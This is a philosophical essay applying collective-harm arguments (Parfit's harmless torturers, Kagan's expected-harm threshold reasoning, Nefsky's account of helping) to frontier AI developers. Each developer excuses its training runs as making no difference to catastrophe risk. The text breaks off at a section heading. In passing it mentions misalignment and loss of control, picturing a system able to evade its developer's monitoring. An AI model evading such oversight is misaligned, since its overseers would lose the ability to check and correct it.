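# Collective harm from many small contributions to an AI capability race

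## The problem: harm from steps that each seem to change nothing

A collective harm is one that many acts cause together, although no single act seems to make a difference. For example, smog from faulty car exhausts can make a whole city ill, yet the air would have been just as bad if any one driver had repaired theirs. Philosophers have debated such cases for decades, mostly using pollution and voting as examples. The same problem now arises in artificial intelligence, where a handful of companies improve their systems a little at a time, and many of the people doing the work think the combined result could be disastrous.

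Frontier developers are the few companies that build the most capable AI systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six firms signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House in September 2026. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists the firms at the meeting as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. A step is a single advance in AI capability by one developer, such as a training run, a published method or a model release. The capability frontier is the level of the most capable system that any developer has at a given time, and steps by different developers raise it.

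In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warned that AI capability might soon grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it. They added that every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI said in a personal comment that going slower would give people more time, but "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally."

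People inside the companies see a shared danger, but the companies carry on. A common justification is that if one developer stops, the others will continue. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a September 2026 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that if somebody can invent the technology, somebody eventually will. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that declining to build AI may simply hand it to authoritarian powers. This is a stronger claim, because it would mean that restraint does harm, not just that it changes nothing.

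### The no-difference argument

Here is the weaker claim, written out for a developer deciding whether to take its next step:

1. If this developer skips the step, the capability frontier will still reach about the same level at about the same time.
2. The risk of catastrophe depends on how far and how fast the frontier moves, whoever moves it.
3. So skipping the step would leave the risk where it was.
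4. The risk gives a developer a reason to skip a step only if skipping it would lower the risk.
5. So the risk gives this developer no reason to skip the step.

The argument applies equally to every developer and every step, so if all developers act on it, they take all the steps and run the whole risk. Either one of the premises is false, or a group can cause a catastrophe without any member ever having had a reason, based on that catastrophe, to hold back.

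There are two different grounds for thinking that the frontier would end up in the same place without a given step. The step may be an imperceptible contribution, meaning that its effect is too slight for anyone to notice, or a rival may take an equivalent step a few weeks later. In the second case the outcome is overdetermined, meaning that it would occur even without any one of its causes. People in the industry tend to treat the two grounds as one, but they need different evidence. The first depends on how much a little more capability changes the risk, and the second depends on how rivals behave. The developers' own staff give little support to the claim that each step's effect is slight. Micah Carroll, who works at OpenAI on misalignment (AI systems acting against their makers' intentions), wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that new models were arriving "every couple of weeks", and he expected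 them to raise the stakes of misuse and misalignment significantly.

The philosopher Julia Nefsky sorts the possible replies into two kinds. One can deny that the act makes no difference, for instance because any step might cross a threshold, or one can accept that it makes no difference but deny that this settles the matter, which means rejecting premise 4. Her *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* treats this as an open problem for moral theories of every kind, including those that don't judge acts by their consequences. Derek Parfit, whose examples still dominate the subject, tried both replies and changed his mind about which was better.

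### Parfit's harmless torturers

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, starts with a case he calls the Bad Old Days, in which a thousand torturers each have one victim. The victims begin the day in mild pain. Each torturer turns his victim's switch a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but by the end the victim is in severe pain. The torturers then reorganise so that each presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. Each switch is still turned a thousand times, so the victims end up in the same severe pain. But no torturer has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse, and each can say that the victims would have felt the same without him.

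Parfit thinks that each of these Harmless Torturers acts as wrongly as before, and his explanation depends on whether pain can get imperceptibly worse. If it can, each torturer adds a tiny amount of suffering to each of a thousand people, which in total equals what he used to inflict on one. If it can't, no torturer harms anyone, and the wrong must come from what they do together. Under Parfit's principle C7, an act that harms nobody can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. He introduces C7 with two people who shoot the same victim at the same moment, when either shot alone would kill. Neither shot makes a difference, but it would be absurd to say that neither shooter did wrong.

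For the torturers, he adds the condition that each must know what the acts do together and believe that enough of the others will go ahead. Some AI developers would find it hard to plead ignorance, since the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

If C7 is right, a training run could be wrong even if it left the risk unchanged. But Nefsky objects that C7 doesn't specify which acts belong to the set. If an act makes no difference to the harm, it is unclear why it should count among the acts that cause the harm. Parfit's answer was roughly that the group who do harm is the smallest group whose acting differently would have prevented it. This excludes Fred Astaire, because the victim would have lived if the two shooters alone had acted differently. Nefsky notes that Parfit later admitted that his refinements excluded the acts he wanted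 to capture. Membership is a practical problem for AI, because C7 alone gives no way to decide whether the set contains only the steps that moved the frontier or also includes a model release that trailed it by six months, or Nvidia's chip sales.

Four years after the book, Parfit withdrew the appeal to groups in an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do* (1988). He had called it a mistake to ignore what people do together, but now he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that the effects of single acts are enough. One case behind the change is the Single Torturer, in which only one torturer turns up one morning and the victims happen already to be in considerable pain from natural causes. When he presses his button, he adds exactly as much to their pain as he would on an ordinary day. If his act is wrong, it can't be wrong because other torturers are acting with him.

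McMahan (2021), in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, agrees about the company but thinks that adding up tiny amounts of pain leaves something out. He imagines a thousand people who each give a barely perceptible shock to a different thousand victims, so that a million people each feel one faint annoyance. Each person giving shocks causes as much total pain as a Harmless Torturer does, but seems to do something much less bad. McMahan explains this by saying that a Harmless Torturer contributes to agony and the others do not. How wrong a small contribution is depends partly on how terrible a thing it contributes to.

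That is a good answer to the objection that each contribution is too small to matter. It is less clear that it answers the objection that someone else would make the contribution anyway. When one torturer stays at home, the switches turn only 999 times, because nobody replaces him. AI developers, however, believe that if they held back, someone else would do the same work.

### A hundred steps and ten percentage points

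The torturers' victims are certain to suffer, whereas AI developers impose a chance of harm. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, objected that Parfit asked only whether an act causes harm and left out acts that raise the risk of it. One of the paper's cases concerns soldiers exposed to radiation in American nuclear weapons tests. The US government disclaimed responsibility for individual exposures on the ground that the many other exposures needed for a perceptible injury had not taken place. The AI developer's excuse is that the other contributions certainly will take place, so this one adds nothing. Together, the two excuses would clear nearly everybody of responsibility. Both are harder to defend once risk is considered, since an act can raise the probability of a harm even when nobody can trace the harm back to it. For example, doctors can know how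 much a given exposure to vinyl chloride raises the chance of liver cancer without knowing which cancers it caused.

In an example with invented numbers, five developers each take twenty steps, and the hundred steps together raise the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Divided evenly, the increase is 2 points per developer and 0.1 point per step, or one chance in a thousand.

Those are only averages, since the example doesn't specify how the rise is spread across the steps. Each step might add the same 0.1 point, one step might add all ten points while the other ninety-nine add nothing, or the risk might level off after the sixtieth step, so that the last forty are harmless. Parfit draws the same distinction in his draft. Where effects simply add up, one more act does as much as the average act, but near a threshold its effect can be very different from the average.

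The example also leaves open what the other four developers would do if one took no steps. If they still took eighty steps between them, and every step added the same risk, the one developer's abstention would lower the risk by 2 points. If they also took the missing twenty steps, the total would still be a hundred and abstaining would not lower the risk. The no-difference argument depends on a particular answer to at least one of these open questions.

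### Having no effect, and being paid to do harm

Discussions of AI often merge two problems. In the no-effect problem, my act seems to make no difference to the harm, so even a perfectly unselfish person may see no point in refraining. In the incentive problem, my act clearly makes things worse, but I benefit from it.

Parfit's example of commuters illustrates the incentive problem. Someone who drives to work instead of taking the bus saves some time but delays a thousand other people by two seconds each, a total of about 33 minutes. Driving clearly has an effect, but the delay falls on other people, and when most people drive, everybody is late.

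The no-effect problem sometimes overlaps with free-riding, but it can also arise when people gain nothing from others' efforts. In another of Parfit's cases, people near a desert can each pour a pint of water into a cart that will supply a crowd of men suffering from thirst, and each pint gives each man only an extra drop. Nefsky points out that someone who keeps a pint back isn't free-riding, because the other people's pints don't benefit that person.

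The two problems also have different remedies. Solving the no-effect problem requires a better account of what the act does or why it matters. That isn't enough to solve the incentive problem, because a developer might fully accept that its next step adds 0.1 point of risk and still take it for the revenue. Either the payoffs have to change, or the developer has to care about more than its own payoff. Martin describes the incentive problem when he writes that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI shares fell after their leaders called for a slowdown. The fatalism he reports is an example of the no-effect problem.

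Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between racing and pacing. Racing means developing capabilities at full speed regardless of the state of safety work, and pacing means developing them no faster than safety work can match. In game theory, an equilibrium is a combination of choices in which neither developer can do better by changing only its own choice. In the tables below, the first number is A's payoff, the second is B's, and higher is better.

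**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both pace than if both race. If B paces, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. B faces the same payoffs, so the only equilibrium is for both to race. Each then gets 1, when each would have got 3 if both had paced.

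**Stag hunt**

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only payoff that has changed is the one for racing against a rival that paces, which is now 2 instead of 4, perhaps because the developer minds the extra danger more than it values the lead. The result is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them can catch a hare alone. It has two equilibria, one where both pace and one where both race, and both players prefer the first. If A thinks B will pace with probability *p*, pacing brings A 3*p* on average and racing brings 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so pacing is better whenever *p* is above one half.

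If A were certain that B would pace, A would pace too in a stag hunt but would still race in a prisoner's dilemma. Martin writes that the companies see their position as "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. But if such an assurance would really be enough, they are in a stag hunt, and calling it a prisoner's dilemma is too pessimistic.

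A stag hunt doesn't require selfish players, either. Parfit notes that when one person's restraint requires a sacrifice and would change nothing else, restraining alone makes the outcome slightly worse. So even people who care only about the common good need to know what the others will do. A unilateral pause, in which one developer stops without waiting for the others, could likewise require a real sacrifice and achieve nothing unless others join.

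### Few developers, each of them large

Most of this philosophy was developed for cases involving very large numbers of people. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit cites an estimate that one vote in a closely fought large state has about a one in a hundred million chance of deciding an American presidential election. The average step in the example above carries a one in a thousand chance, which is a hundred thousand times greater, and each developer takes twenty steps. Climate change is closer to the voting case, since removing one driver from the road doesn't noticeably change the climate. Removing one of five equal developers, however, eliminates a fifth of the steps unless the others make them up. A frontier developer therefore can't rely much on the argument that its contribution is small, and has to argue mainly that others would take its steps if it didn't.

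The replacement argument assumes that rivals would do the same things whatever this developer did. That is reasonable for drivers, who mostly don't know how any particular stranger commutes, but less so for AI developers, who watch one another closely. According to Martin, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown within twenty-four hours. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. Those companies then took much more interest in the practice. He also concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field." The concession is better evidence than the recruiting story because it does not suit his company. If it is right, a step by a leading developer can lead rivals to take further steps, and the harm it adds may be larger than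 its own share of the hundred. A pause could also draw a response, though rivals might use it to overtake instead of slowing down.

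## Whether each small step carries a share of the expected harm

To isolate the effect of a single step, suppose one developer drops one of the hundred steps in the earlier example, and rivals neither replace it nor copy the restraint, so ninety-nine steps remain. How much of the 10 percentage points of risk does dropping that step remove?

The best-known answer comes from consequentialists, who judge acts only by their consequences. The no-difference argument threatens their theory most, because if no act in a harmful series makes anything worse, they have no grounds for objecting to any of them. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) admits that the theory would then fail "by its own lights". He argues that each act might make a difference, and that this chance is enough grounds for objecting to it.

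### A threshold in an unknown place

Kagan's main example is buying a chicken. A butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens only after selling about 25, so most purchases change nothing. But a customer who doesn't know the day's count has a 1 in 25 chance of affecting 25 chickens, so the expected effect is one chicken. The size of the crate doesn't change this result, because a crate of 100 would mean a 1 in 100 chance of affecting 100 chickens.

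Peter Singer (in 1980) and Alastair Norcross (in 2004) had argued the same way. Budolfson (2018) quotes both passages in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences* in order to argue against them. On Singer's made-up figures, a 1 in 10,000 chance of sparing 100,000 birds is worth as much as the certainty of sparing ten.

In Kagan's example, whether a customer makes a difference depends on the final number of buyers, not on the customer's place in the queue. If exactly 25 people buy a chicken, any one of them could have prevented the order by staying away. If 67 people buy one, nobody could have changed anything by staying away. Even the fiftieth customer, whose purchase set off the second order, made no difference, because the next customer would have set it off instead. Kagan starts out by saying that only the 25th customer makes a difference,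 but then corrects himself.

The same reasoning gives a formula for a single threshold. Suppose that a harm of size *H* happens if the number of acts reaches a threshold *T*, and that *N* acts take place. Removing one leaves *N* − 1. That prevents the harm only if *N* acts are just enough, which means that *T* equals *N*. So:

expected harm of one act = P(*T* = *N*) × *H*

If the threshold is equally likely to lie at any of the *N* acts, then P(*T* = *N*) is 1/*N* and the expected harm of one act is *H*/*N*, which is exactly the average harm per act. Kagan's own version includes the benefits. If *n* acts together do harm *B* and good *g*, each act has a 1/*n* chance of causing *B* and is certain to bring a benefit of *g*/*n*, so its expected result is (*g* − *B*)/*n*. That is negative whenever the whole series does more harm than good.

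Kagan rejects a shorter route to 1/*n*, which is to hold each of the *n* participants responsible for an equal share of the result. He borrows a counterexample from Parfit in which five people together save 25 lives when four of them would have been enough. Crediting the fifth person with five lives would justify joining the group instead of saving somebody else who will otherwise die. The 1/*n* therefore has to be derived from the probabilities, and different probabilities would give a different figure.

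There doesn't have to be a single threshold, though. Let *R*(*k*) be the risk after *k* steps, and suppose that a developer has no idea how many steps the others will take, so that every number from 0 to *N* − 1 is equally likely. The expected effect of one more step is then the average of all the increases:

[(*R*(1) − *R*(0)) + (*R*(2) − *R*(1)) + … + (*R*(*N*) − *R*(*N* − 1))] / *N*

Everything in the middle cancels, leaving (*R*(*N*) − *R*(0))/*N*. This holds whether the risk rises evenly, in one jump or in a dozen.

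### The hundred steps, three ways

The example did not specify how the 10 points are spread across the steps. In the first version below, the risk rises smoothly. In the second, the whole increase comes at one threshold, which is equally likely to be at any of the hundred steps. In the third, the whole increase also comes at one threshold, but everybody knows it is at step 60.

| How the risk rises | Chance that removing one step matters | Points saved if it does | Expected saving |
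|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothly | 100% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| At one hidden threshold | 1% | 10 | 0.1 |
| At step 60, as everybody knows | 0% | none | 0 |

If the catastrophe killed all of the roughly eight billion people alive, a tenth of a percentage point of risk would amount to eight million expected deaths.

When the threshold is hidden, a developer who says "my step will make no difference" will be right 99 times out of 100, but that is a poor reason to ignore the 1-in-100 chance of being wrong.

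In the third version the excuse works. Removing one step leaves ninety-nine, still far above the threshold of sixty, and developers would together have to drop forty-one steps to stay below it. Kagan accepts this sort of result. He imagines being shown proof that new chicken orders go out at multiples of 25 and that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens today. His own purchase would be the 67th and would not trigger a new order, so concern for the chickens gives him no reason not to buy one.

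The third version also shows that "share" is an imprecise word for the expected harm of a step. Taken one at a time, the hundred steps have effects that add up to zero, although together they add 10 points. The individual effects can also add up to more than the combined effect. Suppose the evidence puts the threshold somewhere from step 91 to step 110, with all twenty places equally likely. The hundred steps then have an even chance of crossing it, so on average they add 5 points, or 0.05 each. But removing one step has a 1 in 20 chance of preventing a 10-point increase, an expected reduction of 0.5 points, which is ten times the average. Learning that the threshold is close can therefore make a step look much worse.

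Even with the threshold at step 60, skipping a step may delay the crossing. If developers take one step a week, skipping one of the first sixty delays it by a week. In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, Nefsky discusses a corresponding claim about driving. She attributes to Budolfson the view that if one car trip takes global emissions over a threshold, then without it somebody else's trip would have done so an imperceptible moment later. She replies that emissions may one day peak, and if they peaked exactly at a threshold, every trip before then would have been necessary for crossing it. She thinks this is possible but highly unlikely. AI developers take far fewer steps than drivers take trips, so skipping one causes a longer delay, and the value of that delay depends on what people do with the time.

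### Differences too small to feel

Expected-harm reasoning doesn't help if there is no threshold. Kagan adapts Parfit's torturers case to a single victim and a thousand people with one switch each. If no switch ever changes how much pain the victim feels, the expected harm of flipping one is zero, and it stays zero however many victims there are or however much pain is involved.

Kagan responds that such a case is impossible. With no switches flipped, the victim says he is not in pain. If one more switch never made a perceptible difference, he would have to give the same answer after every switch up to the thousandth, when he is obviously in agony. So his answer must change at some point, and the difference there is perceptible, though it may be slight. For instance, if asked a hundred times at each level, he might report mild discomfort ten times before the switch and eleven times after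 it. He might also miss the difference when he compares two neighbouring levels directly, and notice it only by comparing each with no current at all.

In a reply published the same year, *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky accused Kagan of brushing aside the sorites paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces the paradox to an ancient puzzle about words with blurred boundaries. One grain of wheat isn't a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one, so it seems to follow that no amount of wheat is a heap. Something is clearly wrong with that reasoning, but philosophers disagree about what, and it isn't obvious that one particular grain makes the difference.

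Nefsky thinks that many harms, like heaps, may have no sharp threshold. In one of Kagan's examples, every villager takes one fish too many and the stock collapses. Kagan assumes that the loss of one particular fish triggered the collapse. But in a passage quoted in Chappell (2013), *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms*, Nefsky suggests that there may be "no precise triggering point" between a population that can replenish itself and one that can't.

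Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, also thinks that Kagan goes wrong, and locates the mistake in his treatment of the victim's reports. At every level the victim could truthfully say that the pain feels just like the pain one level below, and at some level he could also start answering yes when asked whether he is in pain. Those answers are consistent because each level can feel the same as the one below it while level 1,000 feels nothing like level 0. Similarly, a long row of paint samples can run from green to orange although nobody can tell any two neighbouring samples apart.

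Spiekermann's own solution changes what counts as a consequence. He considers small sets of acts that together would make a difference the victim could feel. An act adds to expected harm if it belongs to such a set and there is a real chance both that the other acts in the set will happen and that they won't. If 999 torturers have already pressed their buttons, the last one is permitted to press his too. By the same standard, a developer could excuse itself only if its rivals' steps were equally settled.

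Other philosophers think that Nefsky and Spiekermann concede too much. Richard Yetter Chappell has defended Kagan's conclusion in a series of blog posts, and his 2013 post distinguishes harms that are vague from harms that come in degrees. It may be vague whether a fish stock is "healthy", but what matters is how well the fish reproduce, and no fish has an indeterminate number of offspring. Each fish taken, or every few fish, makes the stock slightly worse at replenishing itself, and only the point at which people stop calling it healthy is vague.

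In *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, Hedden similarly distinguishes between levels of pain that can't be told apart and levels that are exactly as painful. Each level in a series can be indistinguishable from the one before it even when the first and last are easy to tell apart. But if each level were exactly as painful as the one before it, the last would be exactly as painful as the first. So if the last is more painful, some level must differ in painfulness from the one before it, whether or not the victim can detect the difference. Two objects likewise aren't equally hot just because a particular thermometer gives the same reading for both.

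Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, argues that three leading theories of vagueness all imply a threshold in every case of collective harm, but that none of them guarantees that anyone could perceive it. Someone who thinks that only perceptible differences matter morally could therefore accept the threshold and still deny that crossing it matters morally. *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy*, published in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, raises the more radical possibility that in some cases there is no fact about whether one more contribution played any causal role.

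*Against the no-difference argument* (Elga 2023) gives the simplest reply, which takes no side on vagueness. Suppose a machine causes no discomfort at level 0 and horrible discomfort at level 1,000. One lottery gives the victim a random level from 0 to 999, and another gives a random level from 1 to 1,000. Switching from the first lottery to the second adds one level whatever number comes up, so if one more level never made anyone worse off, the switch should be harmless. But levels 1 to 999 are equally likely in both lotteries, so the switch only replaces a 1 in 1,000 chance of no discomfort with a 1 in 1,000 chance of the worst discomfort on the machine, and nobody would want that for themselves.

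The no-difference argument depends on two assumptions that Elga concludes can't both be true. The first is that no single level makes the victim worse off, and the second is that an act is permissible if it is certain not to make the only person affected worse off. His lotteries rely on the same cancellation as the general derivation of 1/*N*, in which all the states between the first and last drop out. He doesn't address the objection that an act's chance of making a difference may be too small to bother with, which is the more serious objection for AI.

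### Buffers

The 1/*N* result depends on not knowing where the threshold is, and Budolfson thinks people often know quite a lot about that. He describes Richard, who prints paper T-shirts and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000 a month. Richard prints 20,000 at the start of each month and sells the leftovers to a neighbour, who burns them in a stove. If Richard sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 for the next.

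The threshold is precise, and crossing it would lead Richard to print 5,000 extra shirts. For each purchase to cause one extra shirt on average, a customer would need about a 1 in 5,000 chance of belonging to a group of exactly 18,001 buyers. Given Richard's sales record, the true chance is far lower, so buying a shirt has practically no expected effect on how many he prints.

The gap between Richard's usual sales and the threshold is a buffer. Budolfson finds buffers throughout real supply chains. Shops sell their out-of-date meat for dog food, and ranchers absorb a bad year by feeding their cattle less. He adds that a buffer's reliability matters more than its size. If people can be sure of some slack, the chance that one purchase makes a difference quickly becomes minute, and the difference it would make doesn't grow enough to compensate.

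This is a good objection to anyone who treats 1/*N* as a law. The calculation assumed that all positions of the threshold were equally likely, and Budolfson is right, as Hedden concedes, that this is a claim about someone's evidence. But Hedden points out that a buffer only moves the threshold, so to take comfort from one, a person has to know where the threshold now is and how many other people will act. Budolfson gives his readers both facts in Richard's case. Hedden doubts that even industry experts know them about the world's chicken farms, especially over the long run, when lower profits in one year affect investment in the next. Elections are different, because voters can learn from polls roughly how close the race is.

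Hedden also notes an exception. Someone who knows neither the threshold nor the demand might still have reason to think that they are far apart, if whoever runs the system has arranged it that way. Richard, for example, prints enough shirts that he won't run out.

Chappell replies in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) that buffers protect people only while everyone else's behaviour stays predictable. When a campaign urges people to eat less meat, nobody can be sure how many will respond, so nobody can be sure the threshold is still far off. He says this is open to reasonable dispute.

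He is less conciliatory in *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021), where he lists the mistakes that he thinks lead people to believe in harms without individual difference-makers:

- Rounding to zero, which is treating a tiny chance of a huge effect as no chance at all.
- The chunky fallacy, which is saying that a system responds only to large changes, when enough small changes make a large one.
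- The first-increment fallacy, which is generalising from the first act in a series when later ones may do much more.
- Verbal vagueness, which is mistaking a blurred word for a blurred fact, as with the "healthy" fish stock.
- The fluctuation fallacy, which is inferring that there is no definite threshold because luck affects where it lies.

The last of these is the most relevant to AI. Chappell says that some increase in the number of fish taken makes the difference to whether the stock recovers, even if nobody could find out which, and even if it depends on accidents of weather and timing. He makes a related point about Nefsky's example of a machine that registers only whole kilovolts, while somebody raises the voltage one nanovolt at a time. Near one kilovolt, a random fluctuation may flip the display, so she argues that the latest nanovolt needn't have been responsible. Chappell replies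 in his 2013 post that, given the fluctuation that actually occurred, there was still a minimum voltage that would have flipped the display at that moment, so some nanovolt was needed to reach it, even if it was one added earlier.

The list of five fallacies seriously weakens the argument from vagueness, but it mostly doesn't apply to Budolfson's objection. He says explicitly that the chance of hitting Richard's threshold isn't zero. He objects that this chance multiplied by the effect is much less than the average effect, and someone can accept that without committing any of the five fallacies.

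### A probability of catastrophe instead of a felt pain

The debate about imperceptible pain is mostly irrelevant when the harm is a catastrophe that may or may not happen. An increase in risk from 7 percent to 7.1 percent matters even if no one feels the difference, because people would feel the catastrophe itself.

Probabilities are also numbers, so small differences between them create no paradox. If the risk rises by 10 percentage points over a hundred steps, the hundred increases must add up to 10, so at least one must be 0.1 or more. "Is exactly as probable as" is transitive, even if "feels as risky as" is not. "Catastrophe" is a vague word, and people could argue about how many deaths it takes. Chappell's answer about the fish works here too, because the number of deaths matters whether or not we call it a catastrophe.

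An expert can have reason to think that a step raises the risk without knowing the total risk, which is much harder to know. Similarly, somebody who doesn't know a mountain's height to the nearest hundred metres can still know that a metre of snow makes it higher. This answers the objection that nobody has probabilities that precise, and that an expert who puts the risk somewhere between 5 and 20 percent has no opinion about tenths of a point.

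Budolfson's objection applies equally whether a threshold separates two levels of pain or two levels of risk, because it concerns where the threshold is in relation to the expected total. The point about dates still applies too.

Nefsky also raises a complaint about fairness between people who contribute a lot and people who contribute a little. In her climate paper, Ms. Lavish drives her SUV for fun on most Sundays and often travels for weekends away, while Ms. Green has a tiny flat and rarely drives except for an occasional trip to the woods. If one of Green's trips emits as much as one of Lavish's, the two trips have the same expected harm. If both women also enjoy their drives equally, anyone who condemns Lavish's drive on that ground alone must condemn Green's too, which Nefsky finds implausibly strict. Likewise, a cautious developer's only training run of the year would count the same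 as a racing developer's twentieth, if the two runs were equally dangerous and equally useful. That seems less objectionable when each run carries a real chance of killing people, but it does mean that expected harm per step can't fully determine who is behaving badly.

Finally, a step can have an expected harm and still be worth taking. Under Kagan's formula, an act is wrong only if the harm of the series exceeds the good, and new AI capabilities may do a lot of good, in medicine for example. Chappell, in *Universalizability Done Right*, warns against rounding a small contribution down to nothing, which a developer in the running example would do if it ignored its 0.1 point. Chappell also warns against the opposite mistake of treating any contribution to a large harm as intolerable, however trivial or justified it is. A critic who attributed all 10 points to a single step would be making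 that mistake.

### Which version is most like AI

Kagan, Budolfson and the others wrote about chickens, T-shirts, fish and electric shocks, so applying their arguments to AI is an inference.

The third version, in which everyone knows the world will pass the threshold regardless, is the least plausible. It requires someone to know what level of capability is dangerous and that developers will go well beyond it. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* warned only that AI might soon advance beyond people's ability to control it. A developer that believed in a known threshold at step 60 would also have to explain why it hadn't warned anyone at step 50.

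Buffers like Richard's are hard to find at the capability frontier. He had years of steady sales to go on, but a step that raises the frontier produces a system more capable than any before it, so there is no record of what happens at that level. New models also don't arrive at a steady pace. A long run of harmless releases is some evidence that the next will be harmless, but relying on it too heavily comes close to the first-increment fallacy.

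One exception is a developer whose new model only matches what its rivals released a year ago, which puts it in something like the position of Richard's customers. If that level of capability was going to set off a disaster by itself, it would probably have done so already, although another supplier may still put the technology into more hands. The other exception, which Hedden mentions, is when somebody has deliberately kept the total away from the threshold. Safety work could do this for AI. If developers were pacing, one more step would have a low expected harm because of the margin their safeguards left. Racing uses up that margin, so a developer can't reasonably appeal to it while refusing to slow down enough to maintain it.

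The two remaining possibilities are a smooth rise in harm and a hidden threshold, and AI probably involves some of each. The risk of misuse seems likely to rise fairly smoothly as more people get access to more capable systems. Loss of control looks more like a threshold, or several. A system that can almost evade its developer's monitoring is very different from one that can, and nobody knows how many steps separate them. Kagan points out that the expected-harm calculation still holds if there are several thresholds, because crossing each one does less harm but a step is more likely to cross one.

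A third possibility, which Kagan mentions in a footnote, is that each act might have its own independent chance of triggering the harm. Training runs could be like that if each had a small chance of producing a system that caused a disaster. For a hundred independent runs to carry a total risk of 10 percent, each would need a risk of about 0.105 percent. Dropping one would lower the total by about 0.095 of a percentage point, almost the same as the 0.1 in the table, so this case is close to the smooth version.

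These versions all put the expected harm of a step near the average. The exact figure of 1/*N* isn't credible for AI, since steps differ in size and nobody's evidence makes a threshold equally likely to fall at every step. A step could easily carry several times the average or a fraction of it. But a step at the frontier would carry no expected harm only if its developer knew that the danger was either far ahead or already past, and no developer knows this.

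The calculation for a hidden threshold assumes that the steps stop at a hundred, which a developer could reasonably dispute. If capabilities keep rising forever, the world will eventually cross any threshold, and skipping a step only delays the crossing. Nefsky's point about peak emissions suggests a reply, which is that the relevant total is the number of steps developers take before the threshold stops being dangerous, perhaps because safety researchers have learned to control such systems or governments have imposed a limit. If the danger would end at the same time whether or not a developer skips a step, skipping one removes one chance of crossing the threshold too soon. If the danger will never end, restraint can only delay the crossing.

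## Reasons for restraint that do not depend on making a difference

If a developer knew that its next step would not change the risk at all, the expected-harm argument would give it no reason to hold back. According to premise 4 of the no-difference argument, nothing else about the risk could give it a reason. Several philosophers reject that premise. Some think an act can help to prevent a harm even if the outcome doesn't depend on it. Others base the reason for restraint on what the developer is taking part in, or on what people may demand of one another.

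### Helping

Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, thinks philosophers have wrongly assumed that an act must be useless if it won't make a difference. Few voters in a large election expect to cast the deciding vote, yet many see voting as a small but real step towards getting their candidate elected, and she thinks they are right.

She set out her alternative in a 2017 paper, *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference*. Fanciullo, in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, restates it as follows. Suppose that an act of type X could be part of what causes an outcome Y. The act could then help to bring about Y if and only if, at the time of acting, three things are true:

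1. Y may occur.
2. Y may fail to occur.
3. Y may fail to occur at least partly because there were not enough acts of type X.

The third condition excludes acts that play a causal role but are useless. In Nefsky's example, a driver adds money to a parking meter that is already paid up until six o'clock, when parking becomes free. The police see a time later than six on the meter and don't write a ticket. The extra money is part of the reason they don't, but the driver was never at risk of a ticket for lack of it.

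In the version of the hundred-step example where everyone knows that the danger threshold is at step 60, AI developers must together skip forty-one steps to stay below it. If the other ninety-nine steps are certain to be taken, skipping one cannot help. But if developers might or might not skip enough steps together, each skipped step could help, even if there is practically no chance that the others will skip exactly forty, the only case in which one more would make the difference.

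This is a reply to the developer who says that one step is too small to matter, but not to the one who says that a rival would take the step instead. If rivals are certain to make up every skipped step, skipping one can't help keep the total below sixty.

Asker (2023) reports in *The problem of collective impact* that Nefsky also suggests the strength of such a reason depends on how bad the outcome is, how much the act could contribute and how close the chances are to fifty-fifty. So a developer has a stronger reason to skip a huge training run than a minor one.

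Asker argues that the reason can still be too weak to matter. Declining to buy meat has a small chance of making a small contribution, while new laws or alternative foods might do far more for the animals. A little pleasure or convenience could outweigh such a reason. Nefsky makes the same complaint about the expected-harm argument. The objection is convincing for shoppers but has less force against frontier developers, because their steps are what moves the frontier, and each step in the example is one of only a hundred.

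In her 2016 essay, Nefsky calls the obligation imperfect, Kant's term for a duty that leaves some freedom about when to act on it. People must refrain often enough from driving and flying, but a particular contribution, such as a Sunday drive, need not be wrong. Whether someone has met the obligation depends on their choices over time.

A duty to show enough restraint distinguishes a developer that takes twenty steps a year from one that takes a single step, even if all the steps are equally dangerous. It also lets a developer continue some of its work while it negotiates with the others. But the duty doesn't specify how much restraint is enough, so a developer can call each training run a permitted exception. This problem is smaller for a developer with twenty runs a year than for a driver with thousands of trips, because the developer has fewer exceptions to claim.

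### The objection that such help is pointless

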